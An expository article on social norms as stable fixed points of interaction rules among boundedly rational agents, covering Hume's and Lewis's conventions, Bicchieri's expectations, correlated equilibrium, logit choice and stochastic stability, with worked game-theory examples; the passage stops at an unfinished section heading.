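# Social norms as fixed points of interaction rules among boundedly rational agents

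## Norms as fixed points of interaction

A social norm, in the broad sense common in economics, is a pattern of behaviour that people in a group follow because they expect the others to follow it. Standard examples include which side of the road people drive on, what they accept as money, and how a landlord and a tenant divide a harvest. A norm is a convention if another pattern would also have worked. Since about 1990 economists, and later researchers in other fields, have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, to work out how norms form and why they last. The agents in these models are boundedly rational, meaning that they see only part of what goes on around them, look little further than the next encounter, and make mistakes.

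The central idea is much older than the mathematics. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume described two men rowing a boat. They keep time, "tho' they have never given promises to each other". The boat goes nowhere unless their strokes match, so each man has reason to keep whatever rhythm the other is keeping. Hume thought that respect for property had a similar basis, since it suits each person to leave the neighbours' goods alone, provided the neighbours do the same. The rule grows stronger slowly, as people learn the disadvantages of breaking it and become confident that everyone else has learned them too. He explained language and money in the same way.

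One could reply that the rowers have agreed tacitly, as John Locke emphasised people can. But it is hard to explain in what respect the situation is as if people had agreed when they have not. Hume also objected that conventions cannot all rest on promises, because promising is itself a convention. Language is the hardest case for theories based on agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes Bertrand Russell, who found it hard to imagine "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" meeting to settle the word for a cow.

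In the fixed-point view, a norm persists if no one can gain by abandoning it alone, given what the people around them do. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (Mengesha, Sun and Roy, 2026) describes norms as "fixed points of interaction rules where unilateral deviation offers no improvement", and contrasts this with the assumption that a whole population agrees. The difference matters most for norms that people dislike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) points out that many norms are inefficient and even widely unpopular, and that serious social harm, such as that caused by corruption, is not enough to end them. Agreement has difficulty explaining why such norms persist, but their persistence is what one would expect if everyone is waiting for someone else to go first. Force or ignorance of the alternatives could also explain it.

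Property differs from rowing because a thief gains something, whereas a rower who breaks the rhythm hurts himself at once. Restraint benefits a would-be thief only because other people will react to theft. For this reason, Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, reads Hume's conventions as equilibria of repeated games. He counts disapproval, ostracism and loss of status among the things that sustain a norm, which lets him analyse duelling and foot binding with the same tools as money and language. Some philosophers would reserve the word "norm" for patterns that people also think they ought to follow.

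### Games, best responses and fixed points

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that represents everything the player cares about in the outcome, such as money, effort or the neighbours' good opinion. A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every player's action is a best response to the others', so no player can gain by changing only their own action.

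The link between equilibria and fixed points goes back to the proof that such equilibria exist. A fixed point of a mathematical rule is an input that the rule also returns as an output. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), the mathematician John Nash used a rule that takes any list of strategies, one for each player, and returns every list made up of best responses to it. An equilibrium is a list that is among its own best responses, which makes it a fixed point of this rule. Kakutani's theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium, provided players may randomise. It does not establish which equilibrium the players will reach if there are several, or whether they will reach any.

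An interaction rule specifies how an agent picks its next action from what it has seen of the agents it meets. When every agent follows the rule, the current state of the whole population, for instance the share of people taking each action, determines the next state. A fixed point is a state for which the next state is the same.

Young's assumptions are typical of the field. His agents know their own experience and a sample of other people's. They usually choose the best response to the behaviour they have seen, and they meet others at random, with some bias towards neighbours. They do not try to steer the population, because a single person could hardly change a large one within a reasonable time. This reasoning does not apply to a pair, such as two rowers. Young makes an exception for villages and other close-knit groups, where a religious leader or an elder can sometimes change a norm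 by example.

### A game with two conventions

A small game with two actions, A and B, illustrates all this. Each entry is the payoff to the player choosing the row, and the same table applies to the partner.

| Own action | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 3 |

For example, two neighbours might each choose between spending the day digging a shared irrigation channel (A) and tending their own plot (B). If both dig, each gains a lot, but a neighbour who digs alone wastes the day. Tending the plot brings some gain either way, and more if the other neighbour digs.

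If everybody plays A, a person who switches to B gets 6 instead of 10. If everybody plays B, a person who switches to A gets 0 instead of 3. Both all-A and all-B are therefore Nash equilibria, and a population can stay at all-B even though every member would be better off at all-A.

What an individual should do in between depends on the mix of partners. Let x be the share of possible partners who play B. The average payoffs are then

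U(A) = 10(1 − x)

U(B) = 6(1 − x) + 3x = 6 − 3x

and A is the better choice when 10 − 10x is greater than 6 − 3x, which means when x is below 4/7, or about 57 per cent. An agent does not need to know this fraction, or anything about the wider population. It only needs a rough idea of what its own partners are likely to do.

### Equilibria that do not last

At x = 4/7, both actions yield a payoff of 30/7, or about 4.29. Nobody gains by switching, so this is also a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists call it a mixed equilibrium because each player could produce the same odds by choosing A with probability 3/7 and B with probability 4/7. It describes a norm poorly because it is unstable. If the share playing B rises to 62 per cent, B yields 4.14 and A only 3.80, so more people move to B, which widens the gap. If the share falls to 52 per cent, A yields 4.80 and B only 4.44, so people move to A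 instead.

In the all-A and all-B states, by contrast, a few people who deviate earn less than those around them and have reason to switch back. A fixed point to which the population returns after a small disturbance is an attractor, and the set of starting states that lead to it is its basin of attraction. Here the basin of all-A contains every state with less than 4/7 of the population choosing B, the basin of all-B contains every state with more than 4/7, and the mixed equilibrium is the border between them.

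Biologists use a similar idea, calling a behaviour evolutionarily stable if, once common, it earns strictly more than any alternative that only a few individuals try. In the game above, A and B are both evolutionarily stable, but the mixture is not. De, Nau and Gelfand (2017), in *Understanding Norm Change*, prove the same pattern for a family of games with two competing norms. Their agents follow the replicator dynamic, under which a behaviour spreads when it earns more than the population's average. A person receives the full value of their norm if their partner follows it too, and only a fraction 1 − c of that value if the partner follows the other norm, where c is the society's need for coordination.

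Suppose the old norm is worth 2 and the new one 3. With c at 0.5, a lone adopter of the new norm gets 1.5 while everyone else gets 2, and the old norm holds as long as more than 80 per cent of the population still follow it. With c at 0.2, the lone adopter gets 2.4 and the old norm collapses. The dividing line is c = 1/3, according to the formula that De and colleagues derive.

The low-c case also shows that a fixed point need not be a Nash equilibrium. Under the replicator dynamic, people only copy behaviour that already exists, so a population in which everyone follows the old norm will not change, whether or not that norm is anyone's best response. When c is low it is not a best response, and a few experimenters are enough to displace it. A fixed point may therefore not last, and only fixed points that are also attractors are worth calling norms.

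Nash equilibrium concerns one person changing alone, but elsewhere in their paper Mengesha and colleagues describe norms as fixed points that no subgroup can change without loss. This condition is much stronger, and all-B fails it. Suppose 35 per cent of an all-B population move to A together, while everyone still meets partners at random. The movers now average 3.5, up from 3. Yet each of them could get 4.05 by returning to B while the rest stay, so without some promise or sanction the group will probably dissolve. A becomes each member's own best response only when the movers exceed 3/7 of the population, about 43 per cent, though a group whose members deal mostly with one another could sustain A with a smaller share. Individual interest can therefore keep a norm in place even when a group is large enough to gain by leaving it together.

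### Payoff, risk and the worst case

When two conventions are both attractors, researchers use several methods to compare whether one has an advantage over the other, and these methods can give different results.

A is payoff-dominant because it pays 10 when everybody follows it, while B pays 3 when everybody follows B. A is also risk-dominant, meaning it is the better action against a partner equally likely to choose either one, with an average payoff of 5 against 4.5 for B. Nax and Newton (2019), in *Risk attitudes and risk dominance in the long run*, write this condition as a comparison of sums, here 10 + 0 against 6 + 3. In a two-action game like this one, the risk-dominant convention also has the larger basin of attraction, because more than half the population must play the other action before it becomes the better choice.

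B is the maximin choice because its worst payoff is 3, while A's is zero. A cautious person who has no idea what the neighbours will do might reasonably stay on their own plot.

A is only narrowly risk-dominant, by 10 to 9. If the reward for joint A falls from 10 to 8, A is still payoff-dominant by a wide margin, but it averages only 4 against the undecided partner, while B still averages 4.5. B becomes risk-dominant, and the threshold falls from 4/7 to 2/5. This is the usual form of the stag hunt, the textbook game in which the convention everyone would prefer is also the riskier one to attempt. Which kind of dominance matters in the long run depends on how agents make errors.

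### Choosing with errors

The simplest way to model errors is to suppose that with some small probability ε an agent ignores the payoffs and picks an action at random. Every mistake is then equally likely, however much it costs. The main alternative is the logit response, which makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. The probability of choosing A is

P(A) = e^(λU(A)) / (e^(λU(A)) + e^(λU(B)))

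where U(A) and U(B) are the average payoffs given above and λ is the agent's precision (Young's letter for it is β). If λ is 0 the payoffs drop out and the choice is a coin toss. As λ grows, the better action becomes more and more nearly certain, and in the limit the agent always makes a best response. Only the difference between the payoffs counts, and in the A/B game that difference is 4 − 7x in A's favour. The formula gives these chances of choosing A:

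| Precision λ | All partners play A | Half play A | All partners play B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 56% | 18% |
| 1 | 98% | 62% | 5% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 73% | 0.2% |

The value of λ can be interpreted only relative to the payoffs, because doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ. A precision of 1 in one game is therefore comparable with a precision of 1 in another only if the stakes are on the same scale. Young notes that the same formula also describes an agent who always chooses the best action but whose payoffs include random shocks that an observer cannot see, if the shocks follow a particular distribution. A low λ estimated from people's choices in an experiment may therefore reflect mistakes, or private reasons that the model leaves out.

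Noise also changes the fixed points, so the possible norms depend on the agents as well as on the payoffs. All-A and all-B are no longer exact fixed points, because a few people always stray. The fixed points are now quantal response equilibria, states in which everyone's noisy choices are the logit response to everyone else's. With λ at 1, the A/B game has one such state with about 2 per cent of the population on B and another with about 92 per cent, and the border between their basins lies near 68 per cent instead of 57. With λ at 0.5, the B convention disappears. The only fixed point has about 24 per cent on B, and a population that starts at all-B drifts away because too many people stray for B to remain the better reply.

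### Gains and losses

So far the agents have taken payoffs at face value. Economists usually allow for caution by passing payoffs through a curve, so that the step from 0 to 3 counts for more than the step from 7 to 10. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory adds a reference point r, against which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss, and loss aversion ω, the extra weight they give to losses. In its simplest form, a payoff c above the reference point is worth c − r, and one below it is worth −ω(r − c). With r at 3 and ω at 2, the payoffs 10, 0, 6 and 3 become 7, −6, 3 and 0. Playing A against a B player still yields a material payoff of 0, but the agents now treat it as a loss worth −6. Nax and Newton's model also allows the reference point to move as the population changes.

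All-A and all-B are both fixed points of the original game, so the fixed points alone are consistent with a village that digs together and with one where nobody does. Evidence is needed to show which fixed point a population reaches, and whether its members' errors and attitudes to risk affect the outcome. It is also needed to show for whom the pattern is a best response, since people who differ in tastes, precision or whom they interact with do not all face the same choice, and some may benefit much more from a norm than others. A further question is how firmly the norm is held, which depends on how many people would have to abandon it before the rest followed and how long that might take to happen by chance.

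## When a stable pattern counts as a norm

The village where everybody digs and the village where nobody does are both at a fixed point, so on the account given so far each has a norm. Many philosophers think this test is too easy to pass. A town where everyone brushes their teeth in the morning also passes, even though nobody there brushes because the neighbours do. Philosophers disagree about what to add to the test.

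### Lewis's conventions

Most of the discussion starts from David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), which turned Hume's remarks about the rowers into a definition. *Convention for One* (2026) describes this as arguably still the received view in philosophy, while disputing Lewis's assumption that a convention needs a group (a person can also coordinate with her own past and future selves). Lewis's subject was the coordination problem, a situation in which people can fit their actions together in more than one way. According to the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a regularity R in such a recurring situation is a convention if:

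1. everyone in the group follows R;
2. each member expects the others to follow it;
3. the members have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. each member wants everyone to follow R, provided that at least all but one do;
5. each member would want the same for some incompatible regularity, if at least all but one followed that instead.

All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later relaxed "everyone" to "almost everyone". The weaker condition is necessary in models with errors, where a few people always deviate from the pattern.

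A local fixed point requires only that each agent's action be a good reply to the partners that agent meets. The agent doesn't need beliefs about strangers or about what strangers believe, and doesn't need to know that an alternative exists. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated people whose religion teaches that theirs is the only possible language. Burge thought that they still speak it by convention, because the language is arbitrary as a result of their situation, not their beliefs.

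Lewis explained how ordinary people could come to know so much. A driver in the United States has seen many cars, nearly all of them on the right, and has no reason to think the sample unusual. She infers that drivers in general keep right, that other drivers have inferred the same from their own samples, and that they expect her to have done so too. Young's agents also learn from samples, but they make only the first inference. That seems enough to keep them on the right, and it is hard to see how a new convention could take hold in a large society if people first had to make the other two.

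Lewis's fourth condition does the most to separate conventions from other equilibria. In the A/B game, a person playing B gets 3 from a partner who plays B and 6 from a partner who plays A. When everyone tends their own plot, each villager would therefore prefer that the neighbour dig, so all-B fails the condition even though it is an attractor. All-A passes the fourth condition but fails the fifth because its only alternative is all-B, which fails the fourth, so neither pattern is a convention by the full definition.

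Lewis accepted that an equilibrium need not be a convention. He described people who want to dress like the majority but would also like a few badly dressed enemies to sneer at. They are in equilibrium when they all dress alike, but he would not call their way of dressing a convention. Seumas Miller used a stag hunt to challenge Lewis's definition. In his version, a hare hunter does equally well whatever the partner does, so hunting hares cannot be a convention. Hunting stags then has no conventional alternative, yet it still looks like a convention. Miller concluded that Lewis was wrong to require an alternative. (Lewis himself had counted catching rabbits as a convention, under the rougher definition in his first chapter.) The weaker notion of an attractor is more useful for working out which patterns last, because all-B persists whatever the villagers wish their neighbours would do.

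### What people do and what they should do

A more serious complaint is that Lewis described only what people do. If there is a convention about how far apart to stand in conversation, it seems natural that people *should* stand that far apart, but Lewis's definition includes no such "should". Margaret Gilbert and Andrei Marmor both concluded that Lewis's conditions are not sufficient. Gilbert also doubted that they are necessary, since a social circle might have a convention of sending thank-you notes even if hardly anyone still follows it.

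Lewis had anticipated the first point. He argued that once a convention exists, each person knows that the others expect and prefer her to conform, and conforming also serves her own preferences. Other things being equal, she ought to do what serves both her own preferences and theirs, and people will tend to reproach or distrust her if she does not. Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency, since rational agents could in principle follow a convention without regarding it as a norm or punishing anyone. Lewis's argument also depends on the fourth condition, so it gives the villagers at all-B no obligation to stay on their own plots, because their neighbours would prefer them to leave those plots.

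In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms partly by people's expectations. She reserves the term "social norm" for situations in which people's interests partly conflict. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it exists and applies, and would prefer to follow it if they believed that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think one ought to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people would also need to believe that those others may reward or punish them. The population *follows* the norm if enough people also have these expectations. People may differ over how many others are enough, and Bicchieri does not assume that anyone knows the true number of followers.

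This changes the game people play. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 each if they both cooperate and 1 each if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. Someone who cares only about the money defects whatever the partner does. A follower of a cooperative norm instead ranks mutual cooperation first, followed by mutual defection, cheating a cooperator, and being cheated. With arbitrary scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for these outcomes, cooperation is the better reply whenever more than half of the follower's partners cooperate. The dilemma has become a coordination game with two attractors, and the methods of the previous section apply to it.

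Bicchieri's reasons for not defining norms by behaviour alone are harder for a fixed-point theorist to accommodate. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers, repaired leaking roofs at night so that no one could offer help and create a debt, and hunted alone and in secret to avoid having to share. An observer counting gifts would have found almost none and concluded that the Ik had no norm of reciprocity, even though they acted in secret because of that norm.

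Beliefs can also sustain a pattern that almost nobody wants. In Bicchieri's example, many women in a community dislike wearing the veil, but each takes the others' compliance as a sign that they sincerely believe in it and expect her to wear it too. A record of who wears a veil would look the same for this community as for one of true believers, but the two would presumably react very differently if everyone's private opinion became known. A model of such norms therefore has to include people's expectations, as well as their actions, in the state of the population.

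### Replies open to an equilibrium theorist

Lahno (2016), in *Norms as Equilibria*, reviews how far rational-choice theory can meet these objections. In Lahno's reading, the main claim of equilibrium accounts is that a norm can guide behaviour reliably only if people have no incentive to deviate while the others comply. The theory does not imply that every equilibrium is a norm or predict which equilibrium people will adopt.

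The theory makes no claim about motives, so it is compatible with people who feel bound by a norm and never calculate. It rules out only that such feelings could go against a person's interests indefinitely. Lahno objects that the beliefs in these models are all about what is or will be the case, and he sees no way to express within them that something *should* be the case.

One response is to put the sense of obligation into the payoffs. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Players who cared only about money would offer and accept the smallest possible amount. In experiments, proposers usually offer between 40 and 50 per cent, and responders tend to reject much smaller offers. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt accounted for this by subtracting a penalty for inequality from each player's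 payoff.

Lahno objects to this solution because the penalty has to depend on the story behind the money. The money might be a bonus that the proposer earned, or one that the responder earned and the proposer is handing over after taking a cut. The game is the same in both cases, but most people would judge a given split differently. The fairness norm must then be whatever sets the size of the penalty in each situation, and the model takes that as given.

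Lahno also argues that if everyone has reason to follow a norm only when they can expect others to, and everyone knows this, then no one has a reason to go first. He resolves this impasse by supposing that some people will follow the norm regardless and that the rest know it. Boundedly rational agents can escape it more simply because they respond to what they have already seen others do, so a run of accidents is enough to start a pattern. This explains how people come to share expectations, but not why they resent those who disappoint them.

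### Correlated equilibrium

Many norms make people's actions depend on a signal. The standard example is the game of chicken, played here by two drivers who reach a crossing at the same moment. Each entry is again the row player's payoff.

| Own action | Other driver stops | Other driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3 | 1 |
| Go | 4 | 0 |

Each driver wants to go if the other stops, and to stop if the other goes. If nothing distinguishes the drivers, their best equilibrium is for each to stop half the time, which yields an average payoff of 2 and leads to a crash in a quarter of encounters.

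With a traffic light that shows green to one road and red to the other, and gives each road its turn, a driver who sees green can expect the other to stop, so going yields 4 and stopping yields 3. A driver who sees red can expect the other to go, so stopping yields 1 and going yields 0. Each driver does best by obeying the light if the other does, and the average payoff rises to 2.5. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, which consists of a source of signals and a rule for responding to them such that no one gains by departing from the rule after seeing their own signal.

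The average payoff can rise further if the light sometimes shows red to both roads. Let b be the share of encounters in which both lights are red. A driver facing a red light then has a chance q = 2b/(1 + b) that the other light is also red. The expected payoff is 1 + 2q from stopping and 4q from going, so it is best to obey as long as q is at most 1/2, that is, b is at most 1/3. At that limit the average payoff is about 2.67. If both lights were red half the time, universal obedience would give drivers an even higher average payoff, but each could do better by running the red.

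When both lights are red, both drivers stop. This is not a Nash equilibrium of the original game, because either driver could gain by going. Correlated equilibrium therefore covers norms that Nash equilibrium misses. In *Social norms as choreography*, Gintis (2010) argued that most social norms are correlated equilibria, with the norm acting as a "choreographer" who gives each person a cue.

The cue can also be a fact about the situation, such as which of two people reached a contested piece of land first. Suppose the land is worth 4 and an injury means a loss of 6. Without a cue, each person fights with probability 2/3 in equilibrium and gets about 0.67 on average. If first arrivals always fight and latecomers always yield, nobody is hurt and the average is 2. This rule is close to Hume's account of property, but it is not a convention by Lewis's definition, because an owner who is ready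 to fight would rather the other person always gave way.

Gintis also claimed that reaching a correlated equilibrium requires less demanding reasoning than reaching a Nash equilibrium. Rational players will reach one if they share prior beliefs about how everyone will behave, which he attributed to culture. As Lahno objects, this moves the problem of explaining shared expectations without solving it. When the cue is based on incomplete information, Gintis also had to assume that people are disposed to follow the norm even when this leaves them somewhat worse off.

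### Norms as prescriptions with descriptions

In 2019 Bryce Morsky and Erol Akçay published a theory of how such norms could evolve without anyone designing them. In their sense, a norm has a prescription, which specifies what to do on each signal, and a description, which specifies what other people will do. The signals need not be related to the problem at hand. In *How superstitions spread* (2019), a University of Pennsylvania press release, Morsky compares the resulting beliefs to superstitions and says that "they become real because everybody actually follows them".

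Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, sets out Morsky and Akçay's classification of norms. A norm is *rational* if no other prescription would do better when its description is true. Otherwise it is *null*, and players ignore it. A rational norm is *empirically validatable* if its prescription is also a best response to what followers of some rational norm actually do, and *consistent* if its prescription is a best response to what its own followers do. Some consistent norms are evolutionarily stable, and a class of best-response norms is a subset of these. Morsky and Akçay proved that an evolutionarily stable norm must be consistent, so a norm is not evolutionarily stable if it misdescribes what its followers do and its prescription is therefore not a best response to their behavior.

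Two signals and two actions allow four prescriptions and four descriptions, which combine into 16 norms. The table applies the definitions to five of these norms in the crossing game above, with both lights red in a fifth of encounters.

| Prescription | Description of the others | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the light | They obey it | Evolutionarily stable |
| Do the opposite of the light | They do the opposite | Evolutionarily stable |
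| Always go | They always stop | Rational but inconsistent |
| Always stop | They always go | Rational but inconsistent |
| Obey the light | They always go | Null |

If everyone in a town believed "I go, they stop", there would be many crashes. The belief can survive only if other people believe "I stop, they go", so that each group confirms the other's expectations. This pair of beliefs is also a correlated equilibrium, but a very unequal one, because one group always stops for the other.

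The opposite norm, going on red and stopping on green, is also stable. Its followers collide whenever both lights are red, so they average 2.0, compared with 2.6 for obedient drivers. But a lone obedient driver among them gets only 1.4. If these are the only two norms, obedience spreads only once more than half the population has adopted it.

Puelma Touzel restates the theory in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents improve by trial and reward. The crossing becomes a Markov game, played in an environment that changes over time and that each agent sees only in part, and a norm becomes a pair of policies. This makes it possible to work out when obeying the lights is rational. Let L be the extra payoff from going when the other driver stops (1 in the table above). If the lights are never both green, obeying is a best response as long as b is below 1/(1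 + 2L). The larger L is, the less often both lights can be red without giving drivers a reason to disobey.

When Puelma Touzel lets successful norms spread by the replicator dynamic, nearly all starting states lead to the obedient norm for some settings. As the share of double reds falls, a sizeable fraction of starting states lead to the contrary norm instead. Always going is never stable. The equilibrium in which drivers ignore the light and randomise is stable in principle, but a shift of about one in a thousand was enough to upset it.

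So far the restatement mostly changes the notation. In the worked example, the drivers' actions do not affect the environment, and none of the agents learn. The count of rational norms also looks wrong. Puelma Touzel treats 12 of the 16 norms as rational, ruling out all four that prescribe always stopping. But by the stated definition, "always stop, because they always go" is rational, since the payoff is then 1 for stopping and 0 for going, while "obey the light, because they always go" is not. An appendix sketches a more interesting possibility, in which agents take their cues from other agents' actions in the previous round, so a population could supply its own signals.

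Morsky and Akçay's description corresponds to Bicchieri's empirical expectations, but their theory has no counterpart to her normative expectations. Their drivers have good reason to follow a rule but would not be indignant at a driver who broke it.

### Whether it could have turned out otherwise

Another approach looks only at behaviour, not at beliefs or obligations, so that it can apply to animals and machines as well as people. *Normative Feeling* (Anagnou, Polani and Salge, 2025) proposes that a regularity counts as a norm if the members of a community maintain it socially and it is one of several equilibria that could arise in the same environment. To apply the test, one runs the same system many times and checks whether the runs settle on different outcomes.

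The test excludes regularities produced by the environment or by competition. If all the animals in a dry landscape drink at the only waterhole, the landscape explains their behaviour, and they would end up there in every run. Competition for a shared resource is social, but it also ends the same way in every run, because those who hold back lose out to those who do not, and every population ends up taking as much as it can. Anagnou and colleagues call this "social scaffolding".

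Anagnou and colleagues tried the test on a simulation in which 100 agents ate from a shared supply, with 1,000 runs for each condition. In one condition the agents only competed. In the other they could also punish, at a small loss to themselves, anyone who took more than they would tolerate, and these tolerances evolved along with appetites. Under competition, the variance of consumption within a population fell from 0.29 to 0.005, and the variance between the averages of different runs was only 0.002. Under punishment, the variance between runs was 0.038, about 19 times as large, which the researchers take as the mark of a norm.

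The result fits the idea that punishment can stabilise many different customs, but the populations under punishment had not converged very far. The variance within them was still 0.076, twice the variance between the averages of different runs. A wide spread of averages after 2,000 steps could also come from slow drift, so it does not by itself establish that there are several distinct attractors.

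*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) makes the procedure stricter and applies it to language models, among other systems. An investigator should repeat the runs and also remove the agents' means of rewarding and punishing one another, to see whether the regularity disappears. The paper's clearest example of a pattern that isn't a norm is the race among high-frequency traders to react faster than their rivals. New cables cut the round-trip time between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5. Firms push each other to get faster, but no market settles at a slow speed, because nobody can punish a firm for being fast. By contrast, pricing algorithms that punish undercutting with price wars arrived at different prices in different runs.

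Anagnou and Salge also require that populations reach the alternatives from similar starting conditions, which is more demanding than requiring two attractors. If every village in the A/B game began with about a third of its people playing B, all of them would end up digging. Digging would then fail the test, even though all-B would be stable for any village that reached it. The result therefore depends on which starting states one considers similar. The test also seems too strict for some of the norms people care about most. If every community came to forbid theft among its members, the ban would not qualify as a norm, however severely people enforced it.

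Treating arbitrariness as a matter of degree would remove some of this awkwardness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor measures it by how likely the various outcomes were to emerge, and expects almost everything to be at least a little conventional. Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty in information theory, is one bit when two patterns each arise in half of all runs, but about 0.08 bits when one of them arises in 99 runs out of 100.

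## How limited rationality decides which convention lasts

How reliably people pick the better action helps determine which patterns can emerge in a population and how likely each one is. The simplest case is a pure matching game, in which two people each get 1 if they choose the same option and 0 if they don't. For example, two strangers who meet in a narrow corridor each choose whether to keep left or right.

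### How much precision a convention needs

Let p be the share of people who keep left. Keeping left then yields p on average and keeping right yields 1 − p, a difference of 2p − 1. If everyone makes a logit response with precision λ, the population is at a fixed point when

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(2p − 1)))

An even split, p = 0.5, always solves this equation. Other solutions exist only when λ, which determines how strongly people react to a small majority, is above 2. If 51 per cent of the population keep left, a person responding to them keeps left with a probability of about 50 + λ/2 per cent. With λ at 1, that is 50.5 per cent, so the majority shrinks. Even a 90 per cent majority falls to 69 per cent, then 59, then 55, and eventually disappears. With λ at 3, the response to 51 per cent is 51.5 per cent, so the majority grows, and a population that starts at 60 per cent climbs through 65, 71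 and 77 towards 93.

| Precision λ | Fixed points (share keeping left) |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | 50% |
| 2.2 | 25%, 50%, 75% |
| 3 | 7%, 50%, 93% |
| 5 | 0.7%, 50%, 99.3% |

When there are three fixed points, the outer two are conventions and the even split is the unstable boundary between them. Below λ = 2, everyone still prefers to match, but people act too erratically for there to be a consistent choice to match, so a convention requires its followers to have some rationality, though not much.

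These fixed points are quantal response equilibria, which *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) introduced and fitted to data from several experiments. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) traces the choice rule to psychologists who asked people which of two lights or sounds was stronger and found that the answers became more random as the difference shrank. McKelvey and Palfrey replaced the strength of the light or sound with payoffs and added the requirement that players be right about how often the others err.

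Gavin, Cao and Paarporn (2024), in *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function*, proved how many fixed points logit learning has in every two-action game played within a single population. Coordination games have one fixed point when the precision λ is below a threshold and three when it is above. As λ grows without limit, the three approach the game's three Nash equilibria. All other games, including prisoner's dilemmas and games in which people want to differ from their partners, have one fixed point at every value of λ.

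In the A/B game, where A is better by 4 − 7x when a share x of partners play B, the threshold precision λ is about 0.87. Below it, the population has only one fixed point, on the A side, so the B convention needs more precision than the A convention. At the threshold, a second fixed point appears with about 79 per cent playing B, and as λ rises above the threshold, this point splits into a stable convention and an unstable border. If a lone deviator lost 3.5 at either convention, instead of 4 at all-A and 3 at all-B, both conventions would exist once λ exceeded 4/7, or about 0.57. B's slight disadvantage therefore raises the precision it needs by about half.

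The asymmetry also gives a way to choose between the conventions. When λ is 0, half the population plays B. As λ rises, the fixed point that starts there moves towards all-A. It can't cross back over the halfway mark, because a fixed point there would require equal payoffs, and A has the higher payoff when the population is evenly split. A population that slowly became more careful would therefore arrive at the risk-dominant convention without having to choose between the two. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that following the fixed point from λ = 0 in this way selects one Nash equilibrium in almost every game.

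Which convention lasts can change when two players differ in precision. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) analyses two-person coordination games in which one player's precision rises while the other's stays fixed, and finds that play can move to either convention, depending on how precise the other player is. Suppose that against a partner who chooses at random, Ann does better with the first option and Bob does better with the second. If Bob is erratic, Ann moves towards the first option as she becomes more precise. If Bob is precise, he already leans towards the second option, and Ann follows him.

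Errors can even produce patterns that correspond to no Nash equilibrium. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) shows that there can be several logit equilibria in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, whose only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. This doesn't contradict Gavin and colleagues, since two players in separate roles can settle into different habits. Suppose that cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 0.1 if the other defects and by 10 if the other cooperates. When λ is 1, in one equilibrium the first player cooperates 45 per cent of the time and the second only 1 per cent. Because the second player so rarely cooperates, the first loses little by cooperating and often does so by mistake. Those mistakes mean the second player would lose much more by cooperating, and so avoids it. This equilibrium disappears when the players are very precise.

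Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that quantal response equilibrium can fit any pattern of behaviour in any game, even with strong restrictions on the errors. For example, the errors in judging a worse action can average zero and still make that action look better as often as one likes. Goeree and colleagues reply that applied researchers assume errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every action. Under that assumption people choose the better action at least half the time, which excludes some outcomes. A village where 54 per cent play B in the A/B game can't be in such an equilibrium, because A is the better action there. But the restriction is weak. It excludes nothing in the corridor game, and ruling out more requires comparing several games using the same λ.

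### Counting errors

Above the threshold both conventions exist, and if nobody made errors, the starting point would permanently determine which one people followed. Young and Dean Foster proposed in 1990 that rare errors could determine which convention lasts. In 1993 Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Young, applied the idea to coordination games.

Suppose 100 villagers play the A/B game and all choose again every round. Each plays the best response to what the village did in the last round, but with a small probability e plays the wrong action. The village will nearly always be close to all-A or all-B. But any number of villagers may err at once, so the village can move from any state to any other. The share of time it spends in each state in the long run therefore does not depend on where it began.

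The village leaves all-A only if more than 4/7 of the villagers, at least 58, err in the same round, and it leaves all-B only if more than 3/7, at least 43, do. The chance of 58 errors is roughly proportional to e^58 and the chance of 43 to e^43, so the first is smaller by a factor of about e^15. This factor approaches zero as errors become rarer, so the village comes to spend almost all its time at all-A. Game theorists call such a state stochastically stable. In symmetric games with two actions, this method always selects the risk-dominant convention because it has the larger basin of attraction.

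The errors can be spread over several rounds. In Young's 1993 version, which he called adaptive play, people remember only recent encounters and respond to a random sample of them. Errors from different rounds can then move the population to the other convention if enough of them turn up in the same people's samples. The two counts are compared in the same way.

### The potential function

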